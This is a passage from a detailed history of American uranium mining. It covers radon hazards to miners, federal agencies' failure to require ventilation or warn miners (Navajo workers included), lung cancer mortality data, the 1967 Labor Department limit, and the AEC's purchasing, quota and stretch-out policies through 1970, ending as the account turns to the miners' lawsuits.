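Radium in the ore decays into radon, a gas that seeps out of the rock into the mine's air. Radon's half-life is about four days, so a miner breathes most of it out before it decays. The harm comes mainly from the short-lived forms of polonium, lead and bismuth that radon decays into, which scientists call radon daughters. These solids stick to dust and droplets, lodge in the airways and keep decaying there. The polonium gives off alpha particles, which travel only a very short way through tissue but damage the cells they hit. Radon gas itself accounts for at most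 5 percent of the dose.

Inspectors measure the hazard in working levels (WL). One WL is any mixture of radon daughters in a litre of air that will eventually release 130,000 million electron volts (MeV) of alpha energy. The figure comes from air containing 100 picocuries of radon, which undergoes about 220 decays a minute, together with all the daughters that this much radon can sustain. Polonium-218 contributes 13,000 MeV, lead-214 contributes 66,000 and bismuth-214 contributes 48,000, for a total of 127,000, which scientists rounded up. (The lead and bismuth count because they turn into another form of polonium.)

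A man who breathes air at 1 WL for 170 working hours receives one working level month (WLM). At 10 WL he receives 120 WLM in a year of full-time work, and 840 WLM in seven years.

Without ventilation, a mine can reach hundreds of WL. Fans lower the level by diluting the radon with fresh air and by pushing it out before its daughters build up. The buildup takes about three hours in still air, so air that leaves the mine within a few minutes holds few daughters. The power needed to push air through a duct rises with the cube of the airflow, so doubling the airflow takes eight times the power. Operators can also seal off old workings and drill extra openings to shorten the air's route.

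### What scientists knew before 1948

Miners in the Erzgebirge, the mountains between Saxony and Bohemia, had been dying young of lung disease for centuries. *The Uranium Miners*, a chapter by the federal Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), traces the evidence. In 1879 two researchers identified the disease as cancer and reported that it killed about three-quarters of the miners. By 1932 Germany and Czechoslovakia were compensating miners for it. American specialists used the European data to set a radon limit of 10 picocuries per litre for factories, laboratories and offices by 1941, but nobody applied it to mines. In 1942 Wilhelm Hueper, later of the National Cancer Institute, published a review in English that pointed to radon as the cause.

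Nobody seriously disputed the deaths, but some scientists still suspected that arsenic, cobalt or heredity had caused them, partly because the dose from radon gas looked too small to cause so much cancer. In 1951 William Bale and John Harley showed that radon's decay products, known as daughters, delivered most of the dose. Scientists using Bale and Harley's models found that the dose to the lung was 76 times higher than they had thought.

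### Beryllium, uranium and the AEC's New York office

In June 1948, after newspapers reported deaths among workers and neighbours of a beryllium plant in Lorain, Ohio, the AEC set a tentative exposure limit for the toxic metal, which it bought for bombs. Its New York office made every plant that processed beryllium for the agency meet the limit. According to ACHRE, nobody developed beryllium disease after that.

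The same office was then in charge of buying uranium. That summer, Merril Eisenbud, one of its industrial hygienists, and Bernard Wolf, a radiologist, reported on health hazards in the uranium mines. The office recommended that the AEC write health protection into its contracts with mine operators.

Two AEC divisions, Raw Materials and Biology and Medicine, rejected the recommendation, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act gave the agency no authority over health in the mines. The New York office insisted that it would control radon if it bought uranium, and the AEC responded by moving uranium buying to Washington. Eisenbud later said that the office's director and many of its staff quit over the move.

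ACHRE attributes the difference in treatment mainly to timing. Beryllium made people ill soon after exposure, which drew newspaper attention, while lung cancer took ten years or more to appear.

Some officials in Washington agreed with Eisenbud. In May 1949 A. E. Gorman, an AEC sanitary engineer, wrote that the agency had a "moral responsibility" because it bought so much of the uranium. He suggested a contract clause even if it raised costs, and doubted it would seriously reduce production. He also thought it unrealistic to rely on Colorado if the state had only two hygiene inspectors for all its mines.

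### The study and the silence

In August 1949 Colorado officials and the U.S. Vanadium Company asked the US Public Health Service (PHS) to study the mines and mills. Duncan Holaday, the engineer who directed the study, reported in February 1950 on four mines on the Navajo reservation. He had expected high radon readings but found them "beyond all expectations", and he wanted a control programme as soon as possible. At a meeting in January 1951, PHS staff told the AEC that the levels were probably high enough to injure miners and that ventilation could lower them. Those present decided that setting a definite limit would be "unrealistic".

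The PHS had no legal right to enter a private mine, so it needed the owners' consent, which it got by agreeing not to warn individual miners about radiation or identify any mine in its results. Copple found that PHS officials feared miners would quit and interrupt uranium production. Holaday testified that such terms were routine in industrial surveys, but also that "you knew perfectly well you were not doing the correct thing".

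PHS doctors therefore examined miners, sent them any abnormal results and told them only that the study concerned the health of uranium miners. In May 1952 the PHS gave officials and mining companies an interim report that warned of conditions that could seriously harm workers, but the press release opened with "no evidence of health damage from radioactivity". That was true but nearly meaningless, since few men had been mining uranium for even five years. Hueper refused to give a talk to Colorado doctors that same year. He said the AEC's Shields Warren had tried to make him cut the European cancer figures from it.

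The earliest federal warning to miners that ACHRE could find was a pamphlet from late 1959. It mentioned lung cancer as a possibility but gave no idea of the risk.

The committee's members disagreed about whether the PHS should have accepted the owners' terms. The bargain produced measurements that nobody else was collecting. Keeping the bargain for so long is much harder to defend, because a regulation in force from 1951 let the Surgeon General release confidential findings to prevent a "grave danger to the public health".

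### Leaving it to the states

In February 1955 the PHS recommended a limit of 1 WL to seven mining states. Colorado, New Mexico and Utah put it into their mining codes, but ACHRE dates enforcement to 1958 in New Mexico and the 1960s in Colorado and Utah. It quotes Holaday as saying that Arizona only took air samples. Copple thought Colorado's programme was eventually very effective and rated New Mexico and Utah well below it. Measurements from 1966 fit his ranking of New Mexico, where 17 percent of mines averaged less than 1 WL, compared with 45 percent in Colorado, but Utah's figure was higher than Colorado's, at 55 percent.

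The AEC lent the states equipment and experimented with ventilation from 1952, but it would not impose a limit on radon in private mines. In January 1956 Roy Albert of its Division of Biology and Medicine told an advisory committee that people were unhappy about the mines because the AEC controlled how much the industry produced and what it earned. He said the tentative plan was to "sit tight" and let the states act. Eisenbud replied that if the AEC's ore prices did not cover proper ventilation, the agency would simply have to change them.

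In October 1958 the Surgeon General, LeRoy Burney, wrote to the AEC that about 1,500 men in some 300 mines were working in poorly controlled air. He suggested that the government, as sole buyer, could make mine owners meet federal safety standards. The AEC's general counsel, L. K. Olson, answered in March 1959 that nothing in the legislative history of either Atomic Energy Act suggested that Congress meant the agency to regulate mining.

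The AEC did act in the few mines it leased out, because it accepted that the leases gave it the right. The federal Bureau of Mines began inspecting these mines for the agency in July 1959. The AEC amended the leases and closed sections of mines until the operators fixed them. Radon levels fell sharply within ten months.

In November 1959, a committee of federal agencies recommended that the government press the states to do more about the private mines. It advised against a federal law that would override the states.

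### Navajo miners

The federal government had more legal power on the Navajo reservation than on private land. The Bureau of Mines could inspect uranium mines there, and the US Geological Survey could close them, and twice did so because of dust. The tribe's own mining engineer could close them too. But the Interior Department had no radiation limit to enforce until 1967, and its officials chose to wait for one. AEC leases show that they did not have to wait, since the AEC had adopted the PHS figure of 1 WL for its own mines years earlier.

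Mining companies offered Navajo men some of the few paid jobs near home. Spieldoch (1996), in *Uranium Is in My Body*, describes a 1952 agreement between the Navajo Tribal Council and the mining company Kerr-McGee, which the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs encouraged. Pay averaged $1.60 an hour, about two-thirds of what miners earned off the reservation. Some men may have earned much less. One man who started in 1958 recalls in *Navajo Uranium Miners* (In Motion Magazine) that he earned 80 to 90 cents an hour, when he believed the legal minimum was $1.25. He lost one job after complaining about safety and another after complaining about pay.

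The fullest account of Navajo uranium workers' conditions is Dawson (1992), *Navajo Uranium Workers and the Effects of Occupational Illnesses*. In 1989 Dawson interviewed 55 Navajo households through interpreters and collected work histories for 43 miners and 7 mill workers, some of them from widows. All 50 respondents said that nobody had told the worker about radiation. Most of the workers spoke little or no English, and the Navajo language had no word for it. One foreman said that his company had explained the danger to him and ordered him not to tell others.

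The miners also described mines with almost no ventilation, where they drank water that had collected underground. Several said that bosses sent them in straight after blasting, through smoke and dust, but did not make white miners do the same. None belonged to a union.

Dawson found her households through local contacts and lists of people connected to lawsuits, and each had at least one sick worker, so her figures cannot show how common these conditions were across the reservation. But the lack of warnings is what one would expect from the PHS agreement, and inspectors' reports support the complaints about air. According to Spieldoch, a federal inspector found Kerr-McGee's ventilation switched off in 1952 and still inadequate in 1954 and 1955.

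Many white miners were also poorly informed or did not believe what they heard, although they could read a pamphlet in English. In *Voices from the Field*, a University of Utah collection of oral histories, one miner blames cigarettes for the cancers. Another says that he and his colleagues were chasing money and skipped precautions because nobody made them ventilate.

### Radiation levels and deaths

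The Federal Radiation Council estimated that from 1956 to 1959 about a quarter of underground miners worked in air averaging more than 10 WL, and about a fifth in air below 1 WL. Conditions then improved slowly. Spieldoch reports that 32 percent of mines met the 1 WL limit in 1962. The council's figures work out to 39 percent in 1965 and 44 percent in 1966. By then, almost no mines averaged more than 10 WL.

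These averages are rough because an inspector typically took ten-minute samples at a few places, sometimes less than once a year, and many small mines were idle when he came. Copple found that readings in some mines in the 1950s were more than a thousand times the recommended level.

To find out whether radon was killing miners, PHS researchers estimated each man's total exposure from his work history and the readings for his mines, then followed him until he died. The council's analysis covered 1,981 white miners who had started underground before July 1955. It compared their lung cancer deaths over the next ten years with the number expected among white men of the same ages in the same states:

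| Total exposure (WLM) | Lung cancer deaths | Expected deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 120 | 2 | 1.05 | 2 |
| 120 to 359 | 5 | 1.04 | 5 |
| 360 to 839 | 3 | 1.22 | 2 |
| 840 to 1,799 | 8 | 1.01 | 8 |
| 1,800 to 3,719 | 9 | 0.66 | 14 |
| 3,720 or more | 7 | 0.15 | 47 |
| **All** | **34** | **5.13** | **7** |

The steep rise at the bottom of the table is strong evidence against cigarettes as the main explanation, because the most heavily exposed men smoked about as much as the others. Allowing for the miners' smoking would have raised the expected total only to about 7. The top three rows are harder to interpret because they contain only ten deaths. The council concluded that the data could not determine the risk below about 1,000 WLM, but that it was prudent to assume there was some.

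NIOSH, the federal institute for occupational health research, later followed a larger group, made up of 3,238 white miners and 757 others, mostly Navajo, who had taken PHS medical examinations in the 1950s:

| | White miners | Expected | Other miners, mainly Navajo | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer deaths | 371 | about 64 | 34 | about 10 |
| Deaths from silicosis and similar lung diseases | 41 | under 2 | 20 | about 8 |

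That is about 330 more lung cancer deaths than normal. The increase was nearly sixfold among white miners and more than threefold among the others. NIOSH thinks Navajo miners had a smaller increase because they smoked much less. Many Navajo miners were never included in the study, so the 34 deaths are not a total for the reservation. One of Dawson's informants thought as many as 3,000 Navajo had worked in the uranium industry.

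### The Labor Department's order of 1967

On March 9, 1967, Labor Secretary Willard Wirtz read a front-page story in the Washington Post about John Morrill, a uranium miner dying of lung cancer. According to *Tragedy in the Uranium Mines* (MacLaury, 1998), a history by the Labor Department's historian, the reporter called Wirtz that day to ask whether his department had any authority over the mines. The department's chief lawyer said it did, under the Walsh-Healey Act of 1936, which required companies supplying the government to provide safe working conditions.

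The department had used this authority before, when Bureau of Mines staff inspected uranium mines for it from 1959 to 1962. The inspections stopped because the bureau wanted its own legal powers. Congress granted those in 1966, but the bureau had not yet used them to enter a uranium mine.

The Federal Radiation Council was meanwhile considering a limit of 12 WLM a year, the exposure from working full time at 1 WL. Mining companies wanted 36 and unions wanted 4. On May 4 the council voted on the Labor Department's proposal for 4 WLM and split three to three. It split again on an AEC compromise that would have made 12 compulsory and 4 a voluntary goal.

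Wirtz had prepared for a deadlock. The next day he announced a limit of 0.3 WL, or 3.6 WLM a year, and invited comments. He argued that a miner exposed at this level would be no more likely to get lung cancer than anyone else, while 12 WLM would triple the death rate. The council's data could not support such precise claims. Wirtz later acknowledged that the evidence was weak, but said it was no weaker than the evidence for any other limit.

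Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy attacked Wirtz for acting before their hearings. Kerr-McGee said that a limit of 3.6 working level months (WLM) was impossible to meet and that even 12 would take up to three years. Wirtz issued the final order on June 12, after Morrill had died. It set the limit at 12 WLM until the end of 1968 and 3.6 after that.

Bureau of Mines inspectors visited most of the country's uranium mines that summer and found that the majority exceeded even 12 WLM. The department relied on voluntary compliance at first and asked operators how they planned to improve. The Johnson administration later relaxed the stricter limit to 4 WLM and postponed it to January 1971. The Nixon administration allowed exceptions for individual mines and delayed the limit another six months. It took effect on July 1, 1971, half a year after the AEC stopped buying uranium.

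### Could the AEC have made ventilation a condition of purchase?

The AEC had a reasonable legal argument that it could not regulate radon in the mines, because its licensing power began only once ore had left the ground and radon was not "source material". But as the buyer, it did not need regulatory power to refuse ore from unsafe mines. It had set health terms for beryllium plants through its purchasing, yet it did not do the same for uranium mines, and it never asked Congress to settle the question of its authority over them. ACHRE could not see why it had done neither.

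The independent mines are a better objection, because they sold to the mills and had no contract with the AEC. Only the mills and, at a stretch, the mines they controlled operated under government contract, although MacLaury writes that virtually every uranium mine did. The Labor Department had long believed that the Walsh-Healey Act did not cover independent mines. But the AEC already set some terms for their sales by requiring the mills to pay them at least its published prices and buy a set share of their ore. It could also have barred mills from accepting ore from a mine without working fans. Miners would have found this rule hard to evade, because they had no other customer.

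Officials also said, correctly, that mine safety was traditionally the states' business. Congress did not extend federal safety law to metal mines until 1966. But Copple found that when the PHS study began, none of the western mining states had the trained staff or equipment to control radiation. The AEC therefore had good reason to think the states could not do the job it was leaving to them.

Another argument was that nobody knew the safe level or could measure each man's dose. Reliable personal dose meters still did not exist in 1967. But instruments for testing mine air were available in 1951, and a contract could have required a certain flow of fresh air at the rock face.

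Fear of losing production probably mattered more to the Public Health Service than to the AEC. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found no record of officials giving national security as a reason not to ventilate. In 1960 a Colorado mining official said that 98 percent of mines would have to close if forced to meet a limit of 1 working level of radon decay products. But a shortage was a more plausible worry in 1951 than in 1960, when the AEC had already spent more than two years trying to hold production down.

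The AEC could also have afforded to help pay for ventilation, which PHS tests had shown was relatively cheap. In March 1951, two months after the PHS warned it about radon, the AEC dropped the conditions on its development allowance. It could instead have made part of that money conditional on fans and ducts, without raising the price of uranium.

Enforcement would have been the hardest part. Hundreds of small mines opened and closed with the seasons, and mines were slow to comply even with a formal order in 1967. But according to the council's figures for 1963, the largest 13 percent of underground mines employed about half the miners, so inspectors could have protected many men by visiting relatively few mines. Copple credited the AEC with "very effective" radiation controls in mines that the mills owned. That seems too generous, given the conditions at Kerr-McGee's Navajo mine. Still,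 11 large mines that the council studied had brought their average down to about 2 WL, whereas ordinary ventilation would have left it near 10.

Even a loosely enforced limit could have saved many lives, because the deaths were concentrated among men with very high exposures. A miner at 10 WL reached 840 WLM in seven years. At 2 WL he would have needed 35 years, and few men stayed in uranium mining nearly that long.

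## How the government limited and ended its buying, 1956 to 1970

In October 1957 the AEC announced that uranium production should stop growing. Production still more than doubled over the next four years, largely because the agency had already promised to buy the uranium. By 1960 it had more on order than it wanted, and it kept buying until the end of 1970.

| Date | What the AEC announced |
|---|---|
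| May 24, 1956 | It would buy concentrate at $8 a pound from April 1962 to the end of 1966 |
| October 28, 1957 | It no longer wanted production to expand |
| April 2, 1958 | It would allow limited expansion where miners had no adequate market |
| May 8, 1958 | Producers could sell to private buyers for peaceful uses, under licence |
| November 24, 1958 | The $8 offer now covered only ore reserves developed before that day |
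| June 1962 | Mills could buy extra ore from small mines |
| November 17, 1962 | Mills could deliver later, in return for more purchases in 1969 and 1970 |

### The offer of May 1956

At the start of 1956 the guarantee on ore prices had about six years left, and mining companies were planning around its end. Scott and Heppenstall describe producers trying to exhaust their reserves by March 1962 and sending the mills more ore than the government could use. The deadline also discouraged exploration, because a deposit that took several years to find and open might have no buyer once it was ready.

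In January 1956 the McKinney Panel, which was studying the peaceful uses of atomic energy, recommended that the government guarantee to buy a certain tonnage instead of guaranteeing a price. The AEC refused, saying that no producer would then know whether he could sell anything, and that the AEC would need an "allocation" system to share out the total.

From April 1962, the AEC would stop buying ore and pay a guaranteed flat price of $8 a pound for concentrate, with a little extra for a few mills that had not finished paying for their plants. It expected commercial buyers to take over gradually as nuclear power grew.

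The offer's only limit was that the AEC did not have to buy more than 500 tons of oxide a year from any one mine. This was generous, since 500 tons was the amount in about 200,000 tons of average Plateau ore, and hardly any shipper produced even half that much. The AEC set no limit on the number of mines, so its total bill depended on how much uranium people found.

A buyer can fix the price or the quantity, but if it fixes the price, the sellers decide the quantity. In the invented market from the start of this account, a state that pays 16 per unit gets 24 units for 384. Suppose new discoveries then cut every seller's cost per unit by 4. At the same price, the state now gets 32 units for 512. To get back to 24 units, it has to cut the price to 12 or ration its purchases.

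Uranium discoveries had much the same effect. Known reserves roughly tripled in 1956 and 1957. At $8 a pound, the oxide in the reserves known at the end of 1957 would have cost about $3.4 billion before allowing for milling losses, more than the AEC spent on domestic concentrate over the whole programme. Miners could not have extracted all of it by 1966, but they had a strong incentive to extract as much as they could.

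### The freeze of October 1957

On October 28, 1957, Jesse Johnson, the AEC's head of raw materials, told an industry conference in New York that it was "no longer in the interest of the Government" to expand production. According to the AEC's *Report on the domestic mining and milling problems* (1958), the agency told its Grand Junction office not to negotiate new contracts that involved additional mills. The AEC would honour its existing contracts.

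Johnson said the country would be able to produce 15,000 tons a year by 1959, enough for both weapons and power. *Time* suspected that the AEC was more worried about its budget than about oversupply. Johnson admitted that known reserves would last only ten years at the 1959 rate and that he did not know how much uranium the country would need after that.

He also asked companies to keep exploring. According to *Output of Uranium* (1957), a newspaper report on the speech, he called for a major effort to build up reserves for the nuclear power stations of 1970 or 1975. But the people he was asking to explore could not sell what they found. Clyde Weed, the president of Anaconda, told Time that his company would explore more slowly and "sit on" any good deposits until demand picked up. Unlike Anaconda, a prospector with no mill contract usually could not afford to wait.

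The freeze came too late to stop the growth already under contract. Eighteen mills were treating about 14,000 tons of ore a day in June 1958, and companies were building five more that could treat another 7,000 tons a day. The AEC expected American mills to deliver 20,500 tons of oxide in fiscal 1961, twice as much as in fiscal 1958, and foreign purchases to bring the 1961 total to more than 38,000 tons.

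The freeze also left the $8 offer for 1962 to 1966 in place, so a miner with access to a mill still had good reason to drill for more ore.

### Limited expansion and private sales in 1958

The freeze was hardest on miners who had found ore in districts that had no mill, or where the mill's owner had enough ore of his own to fill it. After a survey of these districts, the AEC announced on April 2, 1958, that it would allow some expansion. It planned for about 3,300 tons a day of extra milling capacity to treat ore that miners had developed before November 1957. According to Albrethsen and McGinley, the districts that benefited were southeast Texas, the Gas Hills and Crooks Gap in Wyoming, the Colorado Front Range, and the areas around Moab and Mexican Hat in Utah.

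At Mexican Hat, the AEC enabled independent miners to sell more ore without a new mill. In August 1958 Texas-Zinc agreed to take more of their ore and to postpone delivery of about 1.5 million pounds of oxide until after March 1962. In return, the AEC extended the company's contract to the end of 1966. In 1962 the AEC offered a similar exchange to the whole industry.

On May 8, 1958, the AEC allowed American producers to sell uranium to private buyers at home and abroad for peaceful uses. Sellers still needed a licence. The AEC also said it would consider releasing uranium that mills had already contracted to sell to the government. Canada had announced a similar change the day before.

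Uranium had very few customers. Scott and Heppenstall cite a former AEC official who estimated in December 1957 that all the nuclear power stations in the non-communist world would need 15,000 to 20,000 tons over the next ten years. Mills in those countries expected to be producing 40,000 tons a year before 1959, enough to meet that ten-year demand in six months.

### The withdrawal of November 1958

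Reserves kept growing, and by September 1958 the AEC estimated them at 82 million tons of ore, 4 million more than in June, with much of the increase near Grants. On November 24 it withdrew part of the $8 offer. Between 1962 and 1966 it would buy only "appropriate quantities" of concentrate, from reserves that miners had developed before November 24 in reliance on the 1956 announcement. Deposits found later had no assured buyer after March 1962.

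The AEC was probably within its rights. By early 1958, according to Scott and Heppenstall, it still had not issued a regulation to put the $8 offer into force, and it had said from the start that sellers would need individual contracts. Its cut-off roughly followed the idea behind promissory estoppel, since it protected people who had spent money because of the promise. But a company that had drilled for two years and not yet proved any ore got nothing, although it had also relied on the offer.

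### A quota for every mine

To carry out the new policy, the AEC had to set up the kind of allocation system it had rejected in 1956. Owners applied for allocations, or quotas, for more than 2,500 properties. Investigators found that many of the properties had no developed reserves, and the AEC eventually granted 800 allocations.

The AEC usually based each quota on the ore an owner had developed by November 24, 1958. In districts with irregular deposits, where miners did not normally measure their ore before digging it, the AEC instead used the mine's output from July 1956 to June 1960. It also gave quotas to mines that seemed unlikely to make a profit, because it did not want to substitute its judgment for the owner's.

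The AEC enforced the quotas through its contracts with the mills. Each contract listed every property the milling company controlled and how many pounds the AEC would buy from it. To buy ore from an independent miner, the mill needed AEC approval for an agreement that named the mine and set a maximum quantity.

If a mine had a quota of 100,000 pounds of oxide in ore and its mill recovered 93 percent, the AEC would buy up to 93,000 pounds of concentrate. If the mine produced only 80,000 pounds, the AEC would buy 74,400. The mill could not make up the other 18,600 pounds with ore from a different property, so it would lose $148,800 in sales at $8 a pound.

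The ban on substitution was inefficient for the industry, because a company could not shift production from an expensive mine to a cheap one. But it suited the AEC, which had too much uranium. When a mine could not cover its costs at $8 a pound, its owner stopped digging and the AEC had to buy less. This may be one reason the agency could give quotas to doubtful mines.

Quotas gave the AEC its most detailed control yet over production, because it now limited each mine as well as each mill. They also protected established owners from newcomers, since a richer deposit found in 1959 could not displace a poorer one that already had a quota.

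Many small mines could not survive on what the AEC had allotted them. In June 1962 the AEC let mills buy ore containing up to 20,000 pounds of oxide a year from each eligible small property, under agreements that it approved. If the ore was 0.25 percent oxide, that was 4,000 tons, enough to keep a small crew busy. About 600 properties were eligible, but the AEC capped their combined sales at 1 million pounds of oxide a year, which fifty mines selling the maximum would have used up. An equal share for all 600 would have been about 1,670 pounds, or 330 tons of ore. The relief cost the AEC little, because 1 million pounds was about 3 percent of what it had bought in the year to June 1962.

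### The stretch-out

The quotas kept purchases from growing, and most contracts were due to end in December 1966. By late 1962 the AEC could see that power companies would not be buying enough uranium by the end of 1966 to keep the industry going. It also expected to need far less uranium through 1970 than the mills could produce. Buying at the current rate would add to its surplus, but if it stopped in 1966, many mills would probably close before power companies needed them.

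The AEC responded with the stretch-out, which it announced in November 1962. A mill could postpone delivery of some of the uranium it owed for 1963 to 1966 until 1967 and 1968, still at $8 a pound. In 1969 and 1970, the AEC would buy an additional amount equal to what the mill had postponed, at a lower price.

Take a mill that had contracted to deliver 1.6 million pounds between 1963 and 1966 and chose to defer 400,000 of them:

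| Pounds delivered | 1963 to 1966 | 1967 and 1968 | 1969 and 1970 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original contract | 1,600,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,600,000 |
| With the stretch-out | 1,200,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 2,000,000 |

The mill's annual deliveries fell by a quarter in the first four years and by half in the next four, but the mill stayed open until 1970. The AEC bought a quarter more uranium than it had originally agreed to buy.

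For concentrate from the mill's own mines, the AEC set the price for 1969 and 1970 with a formula. Auditors worked out the company's average allowable cost of mining and milling a pound of oxide from 1963 to 1968. The AEC paid 85 percent of that cost plus $1.60, up to a maximum of $6.70:

| Allowable cost per pound | 85% of cost plus $1.60 | Price paid | Price less cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $1.00 |
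| $5.00 | $5.85 | $5.85 | $0.85 |
| $6.00 | $6.70 | $6.70 | $0.70 |
| $7.00 | $7.55 | $6.70 | –$0.30 |

The AEC's price reached its cap of $6.70 a pound when a mill's costs reached $6.00, so a mill whose costs stayed above $6.70 would lose money on every pound. The AEC paid $6.70 for concentrate from independent miners' ore, whatever it cost to produce.

If the mill in the example had costs of $5.00 a pound, the AEC would pay $2.34 million for the extra 400,000 pounds. Paying $3.2 million about three years later than planned would save it only around $400,000 in interest at 4 percent. The stretch-out therefore lowered the AEC's bills in the mid-1960s but raised the total it paid.

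Although this price was based on past costs, it gave a mill little reason to be wasteful. Spending an extra dollar per pound from 1963 to 1968 would have cost the example mill $1.6 million and brought back at most $340,000 in 1969 and 1970. A mill would have done much better by exaggerating its costs on paper, which is presumably why the AEC required an audit.

The formula also allows a rough estimate of what uranium cost to produce. In the last six months of 1970 the AEC paid an average of $5.54 a pound, which corresponds to an allowable cost of about $4.64. The same mills had received $8 until the end of 1968, so they may have been making more than $3 a pound. However, the mills that lasted until 1970 were probably among the cheapest to run, and "allowable" costs may have left out some real ones. Still, the estimate suggests that $8 was a generous price for a company with good ore.

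Albrethsen and McGinley count 11 companies that joined, but they name only ten, and Union Carbide held two of the 11 contracts. The group also included Anaconda, Kerr-McGee and Atlas, and it ran 12 mills in New Mexico, Wyoming, Utah and Colorado. Several other companies declined.

Negotiations lasted until November 1965. Some companies began slowing their mills in 1963 under temporary agreements that let them catch up if the talks failed, and by fiscal 1966 the AEC was buying only 10,178 tons a year. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Annual Report to Congress of the Atomic Energy Commission for 1964* (1965) put the expected deferrals at about 15,000 tons. Buying the same amount again at the maximum price would have cost $201 million. The actual cost was probably well below that, because most of the uranium sold for less than the maximum and the AEC accepted proposals, which it had requested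 in January 1969, to reduce deliveries further.

Quotas for individual mines ended after 1968. The last contracts expired on December 31, 1970, and the AEC stopped buying.

### Eight years without a private sale

Private sales did not appear until eight years after May 1958, which suggests that the AEC's refusal to license other buyers was not the main reason it had been the only buyer.

The early part of that period is weak evidence, because until April 1962 a mill needed the AEC's written permission to sell to anyone else. After that, it could sell any licensed buyer whatever it produced beyond its AEC commitment. From 1963 many mills were also running below capacity, so they could have produced more to sell. The lack of sales between 1962 and 1966 is good evidence that there were hardly any other customers, and that this, rather than the old ban on selling concentrate, kept the AEC the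 only buyer.

The law still mattered, because the ban on owning enriched uranium lasted until August 1964, and the AEC would not enrich a customer's own uranium until January 1969. A company that bought yellowcake in 1963 could not have turned it into fuel for an ordinary American reactor.

Private sales began within two years of the change in ownership law, which fits Montange's view that government ownership of enriched uranium had made the AEC the sole buyer. But demand was also rising. In 1964 builders started work on three large nuclear power stations, in California, Connecticut and New Jersey. We can't tell from the timing alone how much the new law contributed to the sales and how much the new reactors did. It would help to know who the first private buyers were. If they were foreign utilities whose reactors ran on natural uranium, the American ownership rule had little effect on those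 sales.

This period also provides little evidence about the late 1940s, when the most likely foreign customers wanted uranium for bombs, because the 1958 permission covered only peaceful uses.

Britain's Atomic Energy Authority arranged to take 5,500 tons of Canadian uranium between July 1958 and March 1962, from production that the AEC had contracted to buy but agreed to release. If American mills offered uranium to Britain and lost on price, that would support the view that they sold to the AEC because of what it paid. If the AEC was willing to release Canadian uranium but would not have released American uranium, its permission still mattered.

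### What the AEC owed its suppliers

The AEC kept buying long after its own needs had begun to fall. In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson announced cuts in the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and in April he cut enriched uranium production again. The AEC shut down two buildings at its Oak Ridge enrichment plant and a reactor at Savannah River. That year it also signed five of the stretch-out contracts, which committed it to buying uranium until 1970.

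Most of the Commission's existing contracts obliged it to keep buying until 1966, but it offered the stretch-out voluntarily. It did so partly to even out its own deliveries and partly because it wanted a uranium industry to exist when power companies needed one. Because it had created the industry, it also took some responsibility for keeping it in business.

The Commission was more willing to let foreign contracts expire. In summer 1958 it told the Belgian government that it would probably not want uranium from the Congo after 1960. Around the same time, it expected Canadian deliveries to fall from 11,300 tons in fiscal 1962 to 1,550 tons in fiscal 1963 unless it exercised its options to buy more.

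American producers were better protected, but they could not dictate terms. The AEC excluded later discoveries from its programme, cut its average price by almost a third between fiscal 1966 and the end of 1970, and let some mills close. Indall, the producers' lawyer, writes that in hindsight the industry should perhaps have looked more closely at how often the AEC changed its plans.

The producers' greatest success was keeping out foreign uranium. In March 1963 the AEC proposed to let private companies own enriched uranium, partly because it feared the cost of owning all the fuel for a growing number of reactors. Power companies would buy natural uranium and pay the AEC to enrich it, an arrangement called toll enrichment. This would have let them buy cheaper uranium from Canada or South Africa. American producers asked for protection, except some that also owned foreign deposits.

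The AEC offered not to enrich foreign uranium for American reactors until July 1975. It expected civilian demand to reach about 8,000 tons a year by then, roughly what the government would be buying in the late 1960s. Dean McGee of Kerr-McGee told Congress that he trusted the current commissioners, but that companies could not make long-term investments on a statement of intent, a reasonable worry after the reversals of 1957 and 1958.

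Congress put the protection into law in 1964, in what became section 161(v) of the Atomic Energy Act. The section required the AEC to refuse to enrich foreign uranium for American reactors "to the extent necessary to assure the maintenance of a viable domestic uranium industry", and it had no end date. Montange thinks its supporters chose this method over a tariff or quota because it seemed easier to reconcile with international trade rules, though the State Department warned that it might break those rules too.

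In 1966 the AEC imposed a complete ban on enriching foreign uranium for American utilities. Foreign customers could still have their own uranium enriched and sent back, but an American utility that bought Canadian yellowcake could not get it made into fuel. The ban worked because the AEC owned the only enrichment plants outside the communist world. Owning the plants let the AEC decide whose uranium American utilities bought, even after it had stopped buying uranium itself.

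Producers still wanted this help after 1970. The National Petroleum Council's *U.S. Energy Outlook* (1973), from a task group chaired by a Kerr-McGee executive, reported that drilling for uranium had fallen for two years and called for the government to keep restricting imports for as long as the industry needed the restrictions. The AEC's former suppliers also faced competition from the AEC, because the government had announced a plan in March 1972 to release uranium from its stockpile.

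In 1974, the AEC expected nuclear power to grow rapidly and decided to phase out the ban by the end of 1983. Its successors kept to that schedule, but the expected growth did not come. Utilities cancelled reactors, and the price of uranium fell from $43.25 a pound in 1979 to $17 in 1986. The Department of Energy, which had taken over the enrichment plants, judged the domestic industry viable in 1983 but not in 1984.

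Three producers sued to bring the restrictions back. In 1986 a federal court in Colorado ordered the department to limit foreign uranium to a quarter of what it enriched for the rest of that year and to exclude it after that. An appeals court agreed, but put its ruling on hold while the government appealed. In *Huffman v. Western Nuclear* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that the law required restrictions only if they would keep the industry viable. The department had concluded that they would not, because by then European and Soviet plants also sold enriched uranium and American utilities could buy from them instead.

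## Lawsuits, compensation and mill waste, 1971 to 2026

Navajo miners were suing over lung cancer while uranium producers were suing to keep foreign uranium out. The AEC had closed by then, so the miners sued the United States. A group of 144 miners and relatives of dead miners filed the first case in Arizona in 1980, and 61 more people filed a second in 1981. Their lawyers included Stewart Udall, Secretary of the Interior from 1961 to 1969. His department was one of those that had waited for a federal radiation limit. Judge Copple combined the cases as *Begay v. United States* and tried eleven claims as a sample.

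### Why the miners lost

The miners accused federal agencies of negligence for leaving mine safety to the states and failing to enforce radiation limits on the reservation. They also relied on the "good samaritan" rule, under which someone who volunteers to help must do it with care. They argued that the Public Health Service had volunteered to study their health and then had not warned them.

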